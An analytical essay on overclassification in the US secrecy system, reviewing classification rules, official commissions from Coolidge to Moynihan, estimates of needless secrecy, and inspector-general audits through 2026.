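# Overclassification and the Legitimacy of Secrecy Rules

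## What classification is and what counts as too much of it

Classification is the formal marking of government information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Overclassification means classifying information that needs no protection, or classifying it at too high a level or for too long. Official reviews in the United States have criticized it since the 1950s. Several have argued that it also weakens protection, because people who keep seeing classification markings on trivial material stop taking them seriously and guard real secrets less carefully. If that is right, it matters for any secrecy regime, meaning a set of rules on which information to restrict, who may have it and what happens to those who disclose it, including the rules governments and companies are now writing for AI models and AI research.

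Few people dispute that governments need some secrets. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on the American system, describes classification as a way to keep an advantage over adversaries or to deny them one. Most of what democracies classify concerns military operations, weapons technology, diplomacy, intelligence and codes. Quist also separates classification, which determines what needs protection, from security, which determines how to protect it. Safes, guards and background checks are used only after someone has decided that a piece of information is secret, so a mistake in that decision affects every later step.

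### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

Most American classification rests on an executive order, a directive the president issues without a vote in Congress. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system across the government. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) distinguishes the three classification levels only by the harm that a classifier could reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

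Reasonable people will disagree about where damage becomes serious. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter in the 1997 report of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's government commission on secrecy, reports that classifiers have long complained about this. In practice, they usually chose the middle level. Between 1990 and 1995, 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

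A security clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. To see particular information at that level, the holder must also need it for work, a condition known as need-to-know. Agencies have enforced this condition unevenly. ISOO found "widespread indifference" to it in 1984, and shared computer networks later made it harder to apply. Agencies responded by placing their most sensitive material in special programs with their own access lists. The Moynihan Commission counted about 150 approved programs of this kind in the Defense Department and roughly 300 compartments in the intelligence agencies.

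### Who decides and who marks

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret, such as when an official decides that the range of a new missile is Secret. Few people may make this decision. ISOO counted 1,661 in 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. Even that may be too many, since at one agency ISOO inspected, four officials held the authority and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

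The official then writes the decision into a classification guide, a document that lists which facts about a subject are secret and at what level. From then on, every engineer who puts the range on a slide and every analyst who paraphrases it in a memo must mark the result Secret, which is called derivative classification. It accounted for 94 percent of all classification actions between 1990 and 1995, the Moynihan Commission reported, and about three million government and industry employees could do it. Derivative classification is so much more common because an official makes the original decision once, while other people repeat the classified information for as long as anyone works on the missile.

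Under the Commission's definition, the three million derivative classifiers include both people who copy existing markings and people who apply their own reading of what needs protection, and a vague guide leaves the latter plenty of room. There were thousands of guides in the 1990s, some hundreds of pages long and some contradicting others. When ISOO examined nine guides in 2024, it found eight deficient in some respect, and three either gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the user. At one agency, none of the employees ISOO interviewed used the guide or knew it existed. Nine guides are a tiny sample, but they show how a person can mark a document without having made the underlying decision or being able to find out why anyone else made it. The Commission added that most derivative classifiers did not have to put their names to their markings, so they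 had little reason to think hard about them.

In later counts, derivative decisions make up an even larger share. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* lists 351,150 original decisions and 15,294,087 derivative ones, so about 98 percent were derivative. For fiscal year 2016, the National Archives announced 39,240 original and 55,206,368 derivative decisions, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one.

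In 2018, ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the form on which agencies reported their classification totals because he wanted a more accurate way to measure the health of the system (Bradley, 2018, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*). The next annual report shrank from 69 pages to 12 and had no figure for original classification decisions, as Unredacted noted in *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). For fiscal year 2021, ISOO (2021) introduced a new questionnaire limited to data that it judged useful for oversight, legally required or helpful to agencies. The report for 2024 gives the number of people who may make original classification decisions, but not the number of classification decisions made.

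Bradley had reason to distrust the old numbers. Agencies had extrapolated them from samples that varied in timing and length, and a single "action" could cover one page or several hundred. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research organization that followed secrecy policy, reported that the State Department's Inspector General had found shortcomings in the department's count. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) later reported a retired intelligence official's view that the figures bore no relation to actual practice. The totals are therefore rough at best, and trends drawn from them are suspect. The finding that derivative markings far outnumber original decisions is much safer, since the errors would have to be enormous to reverse it.

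### Nuclear secrets and controlled unclassified information

Nuclear information falls under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act treats information as Restricted Data from the moment it exists if it concerns the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Officials call such information "born classified" because nobody has to decide that it is secret. The Department of Energy decides later whether to release it. In the 1990s, department officials estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the department's classification decisions were based on the Act. ISOO had no authority to review those decisions.

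Overclassification differs from ordinary classification in how much information a restriction covers, whom it applies to and how long it lasts. The executive order of 1995 required an original classifier to be able to "identify and describe" the damage that disclosure would do. The Atomic Energy Act instead restricts a whole subject, so even a harmless fact within it is secret until someone declassifies it. Quist gives the best reason for making that restriction broad. Most weapons secrets lose value as weapons improve, but a terrorist group could achieve its aims with a crude nuclear bomb, so old knowledge stays dangerous.

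Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) ranks below the classified levels and covers unclassified information that agencies must still restrict, such as private records, companies' proprietary data and police investigation files. An executive order created the category in 2010 to replace agencies' own assorted labels, of which the Moynihan Commission had found at least 52 in use. Some staff mistook these labels for a fourth level of classification, and some officials admitted that they had improperly classified information because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise.

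The replacement has been slow. Agencies were supposed to have CUI policies by the end of 2020, but at the end of fiscal year 2024, half of the 82 agencies that ISOO tracked had them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its own in December 2029.

CUI markings govern how records are handled, but they do not by themselves entitle an agency to refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to government records. In June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to change that for some CUI that bears on national defense, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told CBS News that the general guidance in his time as a contractor was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI." The 1995 order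 on classification, by contrast, told classifiers to leave information unclassified when there was significant doubt.

### Four meanings of too much

People who complain of overclassification can mean four different things by it, and they often slide from one to another.

The simplest complaint is that the information fails the rule's own test, because no one could reasonably expect its disclosure to do damage. The Moynihan Commission gave the example of agencies that classified the logistics and administrative support for weapons systems along with the weapons, though it was "doubtful" that disclosing the support information could have done any harm. A classifier should ask whether information belongs to a category that the order covers, and then whether disclosure would cause damage. The Commission blamed the problem on the many classifiers who skipped the second question and classified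 whatever fell into a covered category.

Information can also be overclassified when it deserves protection, but at a lower level than it receives. Until the mid-1990s, the intelligence agencies kept one type of satellite imagery in a highly restricted compartment. They then began to issue an estimated 95 percent of it at the Secret level. The armed forces benefited most, because relatively few of their members hold a clearance above Secret. It is debatable whether the old level had always been a mistake or had only become one.

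Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. Quist recounts that the US Army began breaking a Soviet code in 1943 and that the government made this public only around 1995, about 45 years after the Soviet Union learned of it through its spies.

The last complaint concerns information that meets the damage test and is classified at the right level and for the right length of time, but where the drawbacks of secrecy still outweigh the benefits. The damage test doesn't account for these drawbacks, which include spending on clearances and storage, analysts who never see what they need, and a public that cannot judge its government. In 1995 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed classification at the Department of Energy and recommended classifying information only when the benefits "clearly outweigh the costs." The Moynihan Commission wanted agencies across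 the government to make a similar comparison.

A classifier who ignores the damage test, picks too high a level or keeps a secret too long has broken the rule, and an inspector can show it by comparing the document with the order. But a secret can comply with the order and still do more harm than good. The objection is then to the rule itself, and inspectors who check for compliance will never report it. This is one reason estimates of overclassification run from a few percent to 90 percent. Paperwork errors are a separate problem. ISOO found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents it reviewed in 2024, most often a missing list of sources, but that figure does not measure needless secrecy.

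### The family-day memorandum

The Moynihan Commission came across a memorandum that shows how much the meanings of overclassification can differ. An intelligence agency had sent it to employees about an upcoming "family day", when their relatives could visit. The agency classified it Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover.

The signer's name probably met the damage test, because intelligence services can recruit few secret agents if they cannot hide who works for them. The rest of the memorandum plainly failed it, and was meant for spouses and children who presumably had no clearance. American marking rules allow a document to contain both classified and unclassified portions. According to a National Archives guide, each portion carries its own letter, U for unclassified or C for Confidential, and the document carries a single overall marking. The Commission did not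 say whether this memorandum had portion markings, but if it did, it may have followed the rules exactly.

Confidential is the lowest classification level, so the level was hardly too high. The right duration is harder to judge. The plans were of no use to anyone once the day had passed, but the signer's cover might need protection for years, and the plans would stay classified for as long as it did. The classification is hardest to justify when weighed against the burden of secrecy, because the memorandum would have been unclassified without the name, as the Commission noted, and someone else could have signed it.

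### Legitimacy

An employee who read that memorandum could accept that the marking was lawful and still find it silly. Legitimacy here means the belief, among those bound by a rule, that they ought to obey it, apart from any fear of punishment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Info in Plame Case is Classified, Judge Rules* reports that a federal court agreed with the CIA that the date Valerie Plame Wilson, a former covert officer, began working there should stay classified. The agency's own letter had already put the date into the Congressional Record, the published proceedings of Congress. The ruling settled whether the restriction was legal, but not whether those bound by it believed they ought to obey it.

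Belief can also change when the law does not. Quist observes that citizens accept secrecy most widely in wartime and become less willing to accept it in peacetime. He writes about the public, whereas the argument about overclassification concerns people with access to classified information, who have signed agreements and can lose their jobs or go to prison.

Those penalties make it hard to tell whether people follow the rules because they consider them legitimate. Someone who locks the safe for fear of prosecution and someone who locks it out of conviction behave the same way while a supervisor is watching, and may behave differently only when they are unlikely to be caught. Habit makes motives even harder to identify. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials," a sort of compliance that shows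 no sign of either fear or conviction.

Legitimacy also does not require people to agree with every marking. A person may think a particular secret pointless and keep it anyway out of respect for the authority that issued the rule. An employee who read the date of family day in a Confidential memorandum and told her husband would have broken the rule, perhaps without guilt, but she might still have kept the signer's name strictly secret.

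## The argument that too much secrecy weakens secrecy

An employee who talks freely about family day but keeps the signer's name secret has decided for herself which secrets are worth keeping. According to several of the official reviews, people in her position could be expected to grow careless about both.

Complaints about pointless markings are older than the reviews. In 1907 the US Army's chief of artillery protested that officers were marking Army papers "Confidential" indiscriminately, including one with the formula for whitewash. This account comes from the CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study that the agency released in 2012. The later reviewers added the claim that such markings weaken the protection of secrets.

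### The Coolidge Committee

In August 1956 the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, asked a former assistant secretary, Charles Coolidge, and four retired senior officers how to stop leaks, meaning deliberate, unauthorized disclosures to the press or the public. The Committee on Classified Information (1956), usually known as the Coolidge Committee, spoke to about fifty people, including the heads of the military services, security staff and journalists. It reported in November that the department's two main problems were overclassification and leaks.

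The committee thought the first problem made the second worse. Its members wrote that Americans are hard to govern by rules they do not accept as necessary and reasonable, and gave the failure of Prohibition, the 1920s ban on alcohol, as the classic example. Defense staff accepted the need for secrecy in the abstract, but busy people forget about foreign agents, who work quietly. When officials also classify things that need no protection, staff lose respect for the system and start to see the extra effort of following its procedures as unreasonable.

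Some of the committee's other findings fit this account badly. If overclassification had made people careless, unlocked safes and badly wrapped documents should have been a serious problem, but the committee judged such violations, in the department and in industry, "reasonably under control." It was much more worried about leaks, and it had the strong impression that these came from high-ranking people who wanted to help their own service. The Army, Navy and Air Force were competing for money and for control of new weapons, and when one seemed to gain by taking its case outside the department, the others felt pressure to do the same. An officer can leak for that reason while believing that the document is properly classified. The committee admitted that it could seldom identify leakers, so its account of their motives was partly guesswork.

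It also noticed that staff felt free to discuss papers marked "For Official Use Only," a label for unclassified administrative matters, because those papers carried no classification stamp. The great majority of them had learned to protect war plans. In 1956, staff still took classification stamps seriously and could distinguish them from other kinds of restriction.

The committee's remedies were mixed too. It wanted senior officials to send overclassified papers back "with displeasure," and the department to stop classifying what nobody could hide, such as the look of a new aircraft that the manufacturer had to roll out beside a public highway. But it also asked for faster investigations and stern punishment of leakers. If a press leak did grave damage and investigators could not find the source, the committee wanted a grand jury to summon the journalist. Twenty years later, the CIA study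 found the shortcomings the committee had described "still evident."

### From the Wright Commission to the Pentagon Papers

Congress had meanwhile set up its own inquiry, the Commission on Government Security, led by Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. Its 1957 report also called overclassification a danger to national security, but for a different reason. According to *A Culture of Secrecy*, a historical appendix to the Moynihan Commission's report, Wright's commission thought overclassification slowed down science and so made the country lose its technical lead. Overclassification could do this harm even if everyone respected classification markings.

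Wright's commission wanted to abolish the Confidential level, which is still in use, and to make it a crime for anyone, including journalists, to disclose information they knew to be classified. Within days, James Reston of the *New York Times* pointed out that such a law could have sent a reporter to jail for revealing the deal Roosevelt and Stalin made at Yalta over seats in the United Nations. The press attacked the proposal, and forty years later Moynihan wrote in *Chairman's Foreword* that nobody had seriously considered the commission's proposals.

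The Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System* quotes a 1958 report by a House subcommittee under Representative John Moss, which warned of a "loss of public confidence" when officials withhold information for anything other than true military security. Public confidence matters in a democracy, but the argument that too much secrecy weakens protection depends on a loss of confidence among people with access to classified information, because they are the ones who must protect it.

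The most radical proposals came from scientists. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, called for "major surgery." The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. The task force thought the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent, and that most of the rest should become public within one to five years. Some members would have preferred complete openness in all matters, but the task force agreed that the country would not accept it.

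Seitz's task force inferred from the number of leaks that American society had "limited respect" for the rules on secrecy. Using that inference to show that disrespect causes leaks would be circular. An official may leak a paper that he thinks is rightly classified because he wants to win an argument, and we can't tell from a count of leaks how many officials did this and how many had no respect for the rules. The task force relied little on the claim about respect. It mainly argued that vital technical secrets seldom last more than a year or so, and that openness speeds up progress at home. The Soviet Union had learned about the wartime atomic project very quickly even though the work was highly classified, and progress in computing and microwave electronics had sped up after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

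President Nixon's 1972 classification order included a general schedule for declassifying documents, with four exemptions. The CIA study found that the agency used the exemptions too freely.

The argument reached the Supreme Court in June 1971, after newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret study of the Vietnam War. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* paraphrases a remark from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the case: "when everything is secret, nothing is secret." Taken literally, this is hard to deny, since a stamp on every document would not help anyone pick out the important ones. But no agency stamps everything, and a stamp can still help readers pick out important documents even when it is on far too many. How much it helps is a question of fact that Stewart's remark cannot settle.

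The Pentagon Papers are also a poor example of leaking out of contempt for classification markings. The CIA study conceded that the government had overclassified much of the material, but it attributed the leak, and two others in the following months, to opposition to government policy. It also suggested that the leakers may have learned from the executive branch's habit of leaking to promote its policies.

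The same study contains the best inside account of how overclassification affects people who work with secrets. Based on interviews with CIA staff who dealt with classification, it concludes that "Bad secrets devalue good ones," which agrees with Coolidge. But at the CIA, at least, people who had stopped trusting the official marking protected important secrets more, rather than neglecting them. Since a plain "Secret" stamp no longer meant much, they added special distribution limits and handling controls to whatever they thought really mattered. The agency's central computer system recognized some 1,400 combinations of these markings, and a Secret report with the tightest controls was probably better protected than the average Top Secret document. The controls also made the secrets less useful, because analysts sometimes could not get the information they needed.

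The study also described the Atomic Energy Act as "perhaps the most successful security program in the government." This was only one agency's judgment, but it counts against the view that breadth alone destroys respect for a restriction, because the Act's "born classified" rule is about as broad as a restriction can be. Perhaps people accept a broad restriction more readily when they can see its purpose.

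### Stricter enforcement and lower costs

The next major review reached the opposite conclusion. In 1985, after the arrest of John Walker, a retired Navy warrant officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked the Commission to Review DoD Security Policies and Practices, led by retired general Richard Stilwell, to look for weaknesses in the department's security. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), called the existing program "reasonably effective," though some losses had been serious. The commission found that classification decisions received little scrutiny, and it recommended having fewer classifiers and keeping fewer old documents in storage. But it considered classification policy mostly sound and thought the department was implementing it badly.

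Stilwell's panel was more concerned with discipline. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept., Adhering to Panel's Recommendation, Orders Security Inspection* quotes the panel's finding that staff often violated security regulations, but that typically only serious violations were reported, few of those were investigated, and fewer still were punished. Wilson, a *Washington Post* reporter, wrote that the panel recommended more lie-detector tests and payments to informants who reported suspected spies. The Defense Department quickly ordered the security inspection the panel had recommended.

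Stilwell's findings offer a rival explanation for careless handling, which is that people break the rules because they aren't punished for it. A document left on a desk overnight is consistent with either explanation. But if lax enforcement is to blame, cutting the number of secrets will not help much without stricter enforcement.

In 1993 the Pentagon and the CIA commissioned another review and asked for a simpler, more uniform and more cost-effective security system. The Joint Security Commission (1994) therefore concentrated on waste. It proposed a single level of classification with two degrees of physical protection, and "risk management," which means matching protection to the actual danger. But President Clinton's 1995 order kept the existing three levels.

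### The Moynihan Commission

The Moynihan Commission, formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, was the second commission on secrecy that Congress created by statute, after the Wright Commission. Its members included Senators Moynihan and Jesse Helms; Representatives Larry Combest, the vice chairman, and Lee Hamilton; John Deutch, who ran the CIA for part of that time; Martin Faga; Alison Fortier; and Ellen Hume. Their 1997 report was unanimous, which is notable because Moynihan was a Democrat and Helms was one of the most conservative Republicans in the Senate.

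The Moynihan Commission's report counts for less as independent confirmation of the argument, because the members started from the same claim before hearing any witnesses. Moynihan explained that Congress set up the Commission on the judgment that the government could not protect secrecy without reducing it.

Their most original idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Ordinary agencies must publish their rules, and since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 citizens have been able to question and challenge those rules in court. Classification decisions are also rules, about what people may know, but the 1946 law exempted military and foreign affairs. Moynihan (1997), in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, called secrecy "the ultimate mode of regulation" because citizens do not know that it applies to them.

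The comparison helps explain why secrecy grows, since people who cannot see a rule cannot object to it. But it does not show that this growth weakens protection, because a company can resent its regulators and think many of their rules are absurd, yet still comply with all of them.

The Commission connected growth with weaker protection by saying that many people inside the government no longer trusted the system. In support, the *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* observes that officials of unquestioned loyalty now revealed classified information almost routinely, to win policy disputes or to promote settled policy. The Commission complained that this rewarded the least scrupulous. Seitz had already inferred disrespect from leaks in the same way, and the motive of winning an argument is close to the one Coolidge had found.

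Distrust of the secrecy system can also mean two different things. Moynihan recounts how a deputy secretary of state told a Senate committee why nobody had written down President Clinton's decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia. The official said that written information is more likely to come out. He doubted the system's ability to keep a secret, and he responded by being more secretive. Someone who thinks a marking is unjustified distrusts the judgment behind it, and may become less careful. The Commission's argument depends on this second kind of distrust, but the Bosnia story is evidence only of the first.

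Moynihan also often cited a number that overstates how many new secrets officials created. He told the Senate that they had created roughly 400,000 at the Top Secret level in 1995, and asked his readers whether disclosing any one of them could really cause "exceptionally grave damage." Only 21,871 of these, about a twentieth, were original decisions. That is still a lot, but the other 374,244 were derivative, mostly repeats of existing secrets.

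The Commission concluded, "Secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall." It wanted no tolerance for leaks of the secrets that remained, such as the names of intelligence sources whose lives would be at risk.

To bring this about, the Commission proposed a statute in six sections. Officials could classify information only if there was a demonstrable need to do so for national security. They would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure and, in cases of significant doubt, leave the information unclassified. Classified information would be declassified after ten years unless the agency recertified it, and after thirty years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or an activity still under way. The president would still choose which subjects to protect but would have to publish the procedures for public comment. Agencies could not use the law to withhold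 information from Congress, and a National Declassification Center would coordinate the release of old records. The Commission hoped the law would give officials "grounds for saying No" and supervisors grounds for questioning classification decisions, though it did not expect habits to change quickly.

On May 7, 1997, Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate, and Combest and Hamilton sponsored a companion bill in the House. Congress enacted neither bill, but President Obama set up a National Declassification Center by executive order in 2009. Moynihan was surest of a historical result, which was that the Commission had encouraged the National Security Agency to release the VENONA files, its decoded Soviet spy messages from the 1940s.

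The Commission knew that earlier reviews had had little impact, and its own main proposal had little impact either. As a result, nobody found out whether a legal limit on secrecy would have made the remaining secrets safer.

### The argument in five steps

None of the reviews sets out the whole argument in order. Put together from Coolidge, Seitz and Moynihan, it runs as follows:

1. Officials classify much information that does not need it.
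2. People with access notice this, and a marking comes to tell them less about whether disclosure would do harm.
3. Their disrespect spreads from the unjustified markings to the justified ones.
4. People who disrespect the markings leak more and handle secrets more carelessly.
5. Narrower secrecy would therefore protect the important secrets better.

The reviews are most convincing about how much information is classified needlessly. They disagreed about the remedy, but all criticized how officials classified information. Even Stilwell's panel, which had been looking for spies, thought classification decisions got too little scrutiny.

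Coolidge's interviews and the CIA's provide some evidence that the markings had lost meaning for insiders. At the CIA, stamping a paper "Secret" had become such a reflex that if an officer forgot, the secretary did it. An employee who sees this every day learns that the stamp is a poor guide to the contents. Still, the staff Coolidge described distinguished sharply between papers with a classification stamp and those without one, so the stamp had not lost all meaning.

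The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disrespect spreads to justified markings. It rests mainly on Coolidge's comparison with Prohibition, when drinkers broke a law they thought unreasonable. That is equivalent to defense staff ignoring markings they think are silly, which is not in dispute. To show that disrespect spreads, the committee would have needed evidence that Prohibition also made people more willing to break laws they agreed with, such as the law against theft, and it did not claim this. It also conceded that its principle has less force in the military than in civilian life.

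The reviews mostly explain leaks and carelessness by causes other than disrespect for classification. Coolidge blamed competition between the services and weak punishment as well as overclassification, the CIA study blamed opposition to policy, and Stilwell's panel blamed poor enforcement. Disrespect could still be a further cause, since an officer who already wants to leak to help his service may find it easier if he thinks the stamp means nothing. But the reviewers never tried to separate the causes, for example by checking whether offices that overclassified more also lost more secrets.

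Even if all of this were true, narrower secrecy might not protect more. Lost respect might not return when the pointless markings disappear. Officials told to classify less will also make mistakes, and some of what they release will help an adversary. The Coolidge Committee acknowledged that some of its own proposals might help an adversary, although it thought they would merely save a potential enemy some time and effort. Narrower secrecy protects more only if the gain in respect outweighs such losses, and the reviewers offered only their judgment that it would.

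### Protection spread too thin

The same reviews also make a separate argument, that overclassification uses up limited resources. An agency that uses some of its guards, safes, background checks and security staff's attention on information that needs no protection has less left for information that does. The Coolidge Committee wrote that the system had become so overloaded that the protection of real secrets had suffered. Seitz's task force added that if the volume were cut to a tenth, officials could control the remaining information more thoughtfully and effectively.

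Too much secrecy can weaken secrecy even when employees respect the rules. A department whose employees take every classification marking seriously could still have too few investigators to check everyone who holds a clearance, or too few inspectors to visit every safe. Employees in another department might not take the markings seriously, even if it had unlimited money. More funding would help the first department but not the second, where better explanations of why things are secret might help even if the number of secrets stayed the same.

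The reviewers did not distinguish between the two. In a single passage, the Moynihan Commission said that avoiding unnecessary classification would make better use of limited resources, and that more careful decisions would help officials understand why information needs protection and so guard it better. The most famous sentence in the Coolidge report is ambiguous in the same way. It blames a "casual attitude toward classified information" on "the mass of classified papers." People may grow casual because they think most of the papers are harmless, or because there are too many to handle carefully. The second would happen even if every paper needed to be classified.

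There is more evidence for the argument about resources, at least for its premise. ISOO put the direct cost of secrecy at $5.2 billion for 1996, a figure that Moynihan cited to the Senate. The reviews also report that more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still classified in the mid-1990s. But the benefit of cutting secrets depends on what happens to the savings. If the Pentagon had cut its technical secrets by 90 percent and kept the same security staff, they could have given each remaining secret ten times as much attention. The Pentagon could just as well have cut the staff. Many costs also barely depend on the number of secrets, since a laboratory with a few real secrets still needs a fence, a guard and cleared employees. Seitz's task force did not examine the monetary cost of security, and Coolidge named no secret that the department had lost because its guards were busy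 with something trivial.

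## How much is overclassified, and why

The damage from excess secrecy depends on how much officials classify unnecessarily, whether it erodes respect for the rules or only ties up guards and safes. People who knew the American system well have estimated the unnecessary share at anywhere from 1 to 90 percent.

### Four estimates

The Moynihan Commission collected four well-known judgments on overclassification from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the Defense Department's inspector general, the staff of two House subcommittees, and Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council.

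| Who | Judgment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO, 1982 to 1996 | 1 to 10 percent of classified documents are needlessly classified | Inspectors' reviews of documents, and the director's own estimates |
| Defense Department's inspector general, 1995 | The process is "fundamentally sound" (no percentage) | A white paper on the department's own practice |
| House subcommittee staff, 1985 | "Roughly nine-tenths" of classified information would no longer qualify | Comparison with a new system that the staff proposed |
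| McDaniel, published 1991 | Only 10 percent of classification is for "legitimate protection of secrets" | Personal judgment |

ISOO's figure has the clearest basis. For its 1992 report, the office reviewed nearly 11,000 classified documents and concluded that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and another 1.7 percent were questionable, about 350 documents in all. Its director, Steven Garfinkel, usually gave estimates higher than his inspectors' counts. He told Congress in 1982 that about 5 percent of the documents his office reviewed clearly did not merit classification, and in 1996 he told the Commission's staff that the problem was between 5 and 10 percent "at most."

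ISOO had no authority over nuclear information, and by 1997 it had not yet reviewed the special access programs. Even in the mid-1980s, when it was busiest, it visited each agency about once a year. These gaps could make the figure too high or too low, since the most restricted programs may well hold a larger share of real secrets.

Counting whole documents probably makes the figure too low. One secret sentence is enough to make a whole document classified, so an inspector who asks whether a document belongs in the system will approve many that are almost entirely harmless. The inspector would have approved the family-day memorandum, and also the agenda for one of the Commission's own meetings, which an intelligence agency classified in full because a single word revealed a secret relationship.

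The House staff's 90 percent is the share of existing secrets that would have fallen outside the system they wanted. It could be correct even if nearly every document complied with the order then in force. It is therefore compatible with ISOO's 3 percent, because ISOO counted only violations of that order. Seitz's task force had made the same kind of claim as the staff in 1970, when it suggested cutting the Pentagon's technical secrets by 90 percent.

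McDaniel's 10 percent figure is harder to interpret. "Legitimate" could refer to the content of the information or to the motives of the person who classified it, and the Commission quoted only the phrase. A senior White House official is also unlikely to see a random sample of what three million people mark as classified.

In 1995 the inspector general, who was judging his own department, denied that its classified holdings were so large because officials classified too much. His conclusion covers only the decision to classify. Holdings also grow when nobody declassifies old papers, so a department could classify new documents properly and still keep them secret for decades too long.

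Much of the disagreement comes from people defining overclassification differently. The Commission thought attempts at a precise figure might be futile, but Congress later asked for something close to one.

### Inspections under the 2010 Act

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspectors general of agencies with original classifiers to check whether their agencies followed the classification rules and to look for practices that led to persistent misclassification. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a report from GAO, Congress's auditing office, had already discussed classification errors at the Pentagon and described a review of documents there that found some questionable decisions.

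The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) says that national policy did not define overclassification. ISOO supplied a working definition, under which information is overclassified if it fails one or more of the executive order's standards for classification. The DOJ Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain* (2013) quotes the same definition and adds that overclassification includes classifying information at too high a level. Neither version covers information that meets every standard but whose secrecy does more harm than good.

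Defense Department inspectors reviewed 1,260 classified documents and 342 classification guides and interviewed 21 original and 129 derivative classifiers. They found "some instances" of overclassification, but the most common fault was incorrect marking. They did not believe that anyone had overclassified information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, or that overclassification had prevented or delayed the release of information that needed no protection. The last claim is odd, because needlessly classified information is by definition information the public could have had.

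The inspectors also worked mainly in the Navy, the Air Force and the combatant commands. The Army and two other bodies evaluated themselves using their own procedures, and the DoD Inspector General did not verify what they reported.

Inspectors at the Justice Department examined a small sample of documents from fiscal year 2012 and saw no sign of widespread misclassification. They did find several documents in which staff had marked unclassified information as classified, and officials generally agreed that the markings were wrong. In one case highlighted by Courthouse News, an FBI official had classified a terrorist watch list that was supposed to be public, and told the inspectors he was following the practice of another intelligence agency where he had worked. In another, an official in the National Security Division had treated laws and statutes as secret.

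The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the Pentagon evaluation superficial and objected that it dealt mainly with how officials classify rather than what they classify. The criticism is fair, and the rules for derivative classification make the problem worse. If a classification guide wrongly makes a missile's range secret, every engineer who copies the marking has still marked correctly, and an auditor who compares the engineers' slides with the guide will find no error. The Pentagon's inspectors also read guides, but few auditors are in a position to overrule one, because that means telling the official responsible for a weapon that he misjudged what an enemy could do with the information.

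The inspections had modest effects. When inspectors returned in 2016, the Pentagon had fully carried out 2 of the 13 recommendations and partly carried out the other 11, according to the results reproduced in The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*.

### The record in 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper noted in September 2026 that the last government-wide counts of classification decisions were for 2017, when ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. Those counts don't show how much is overclassified, because they include both justified and unjustified decisions.

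The best recent numbers are for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Every CUI document at the Pentagon must have a block on its first page that names the office it came from and the kind of information it contains. The department's components reported that the block was missing from 9 percent of the roughly 48,000 documents they reviewed from 2023 and 11 percent of the roughly 26,000 from 2024. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) compares those figures with results from the inspector general's own staff. An audit of 300 documents in 2023 found that 48 percent had no block. In a later group of 40 types of document, 28 either had no block or still carried the old "For Official Use Only" label.

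The DoD Inspector General's samples are weak. The 300 documents were not a statistical sample, and the 40 types all came from one originator and supported one operation connected with military aid to Ukraine. A missing block is also a formal error, and is little evidence of whether the information needed protection. But when outsiders find four or five times as many errors as insiders report, it is reasonable to doubt other self-assessments, including those used in the 2013 evaluation.

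Pentagon leaders are now much more critical of classification than the inspector general was in 1995. In an October 5, 2026 memorandum quoted by ExecutiveGov, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures were endangering the department's mission and led to "incorrect classifications that burden our national security systems." He ordered a trial of software to help with classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Air Force officials had described hundreds of original classifiers working with archaic programs in an August notice to industry. The officials listed high error rates and frequent overclassification among the results, and put the department's backlog of paper records at about 140 million pages.

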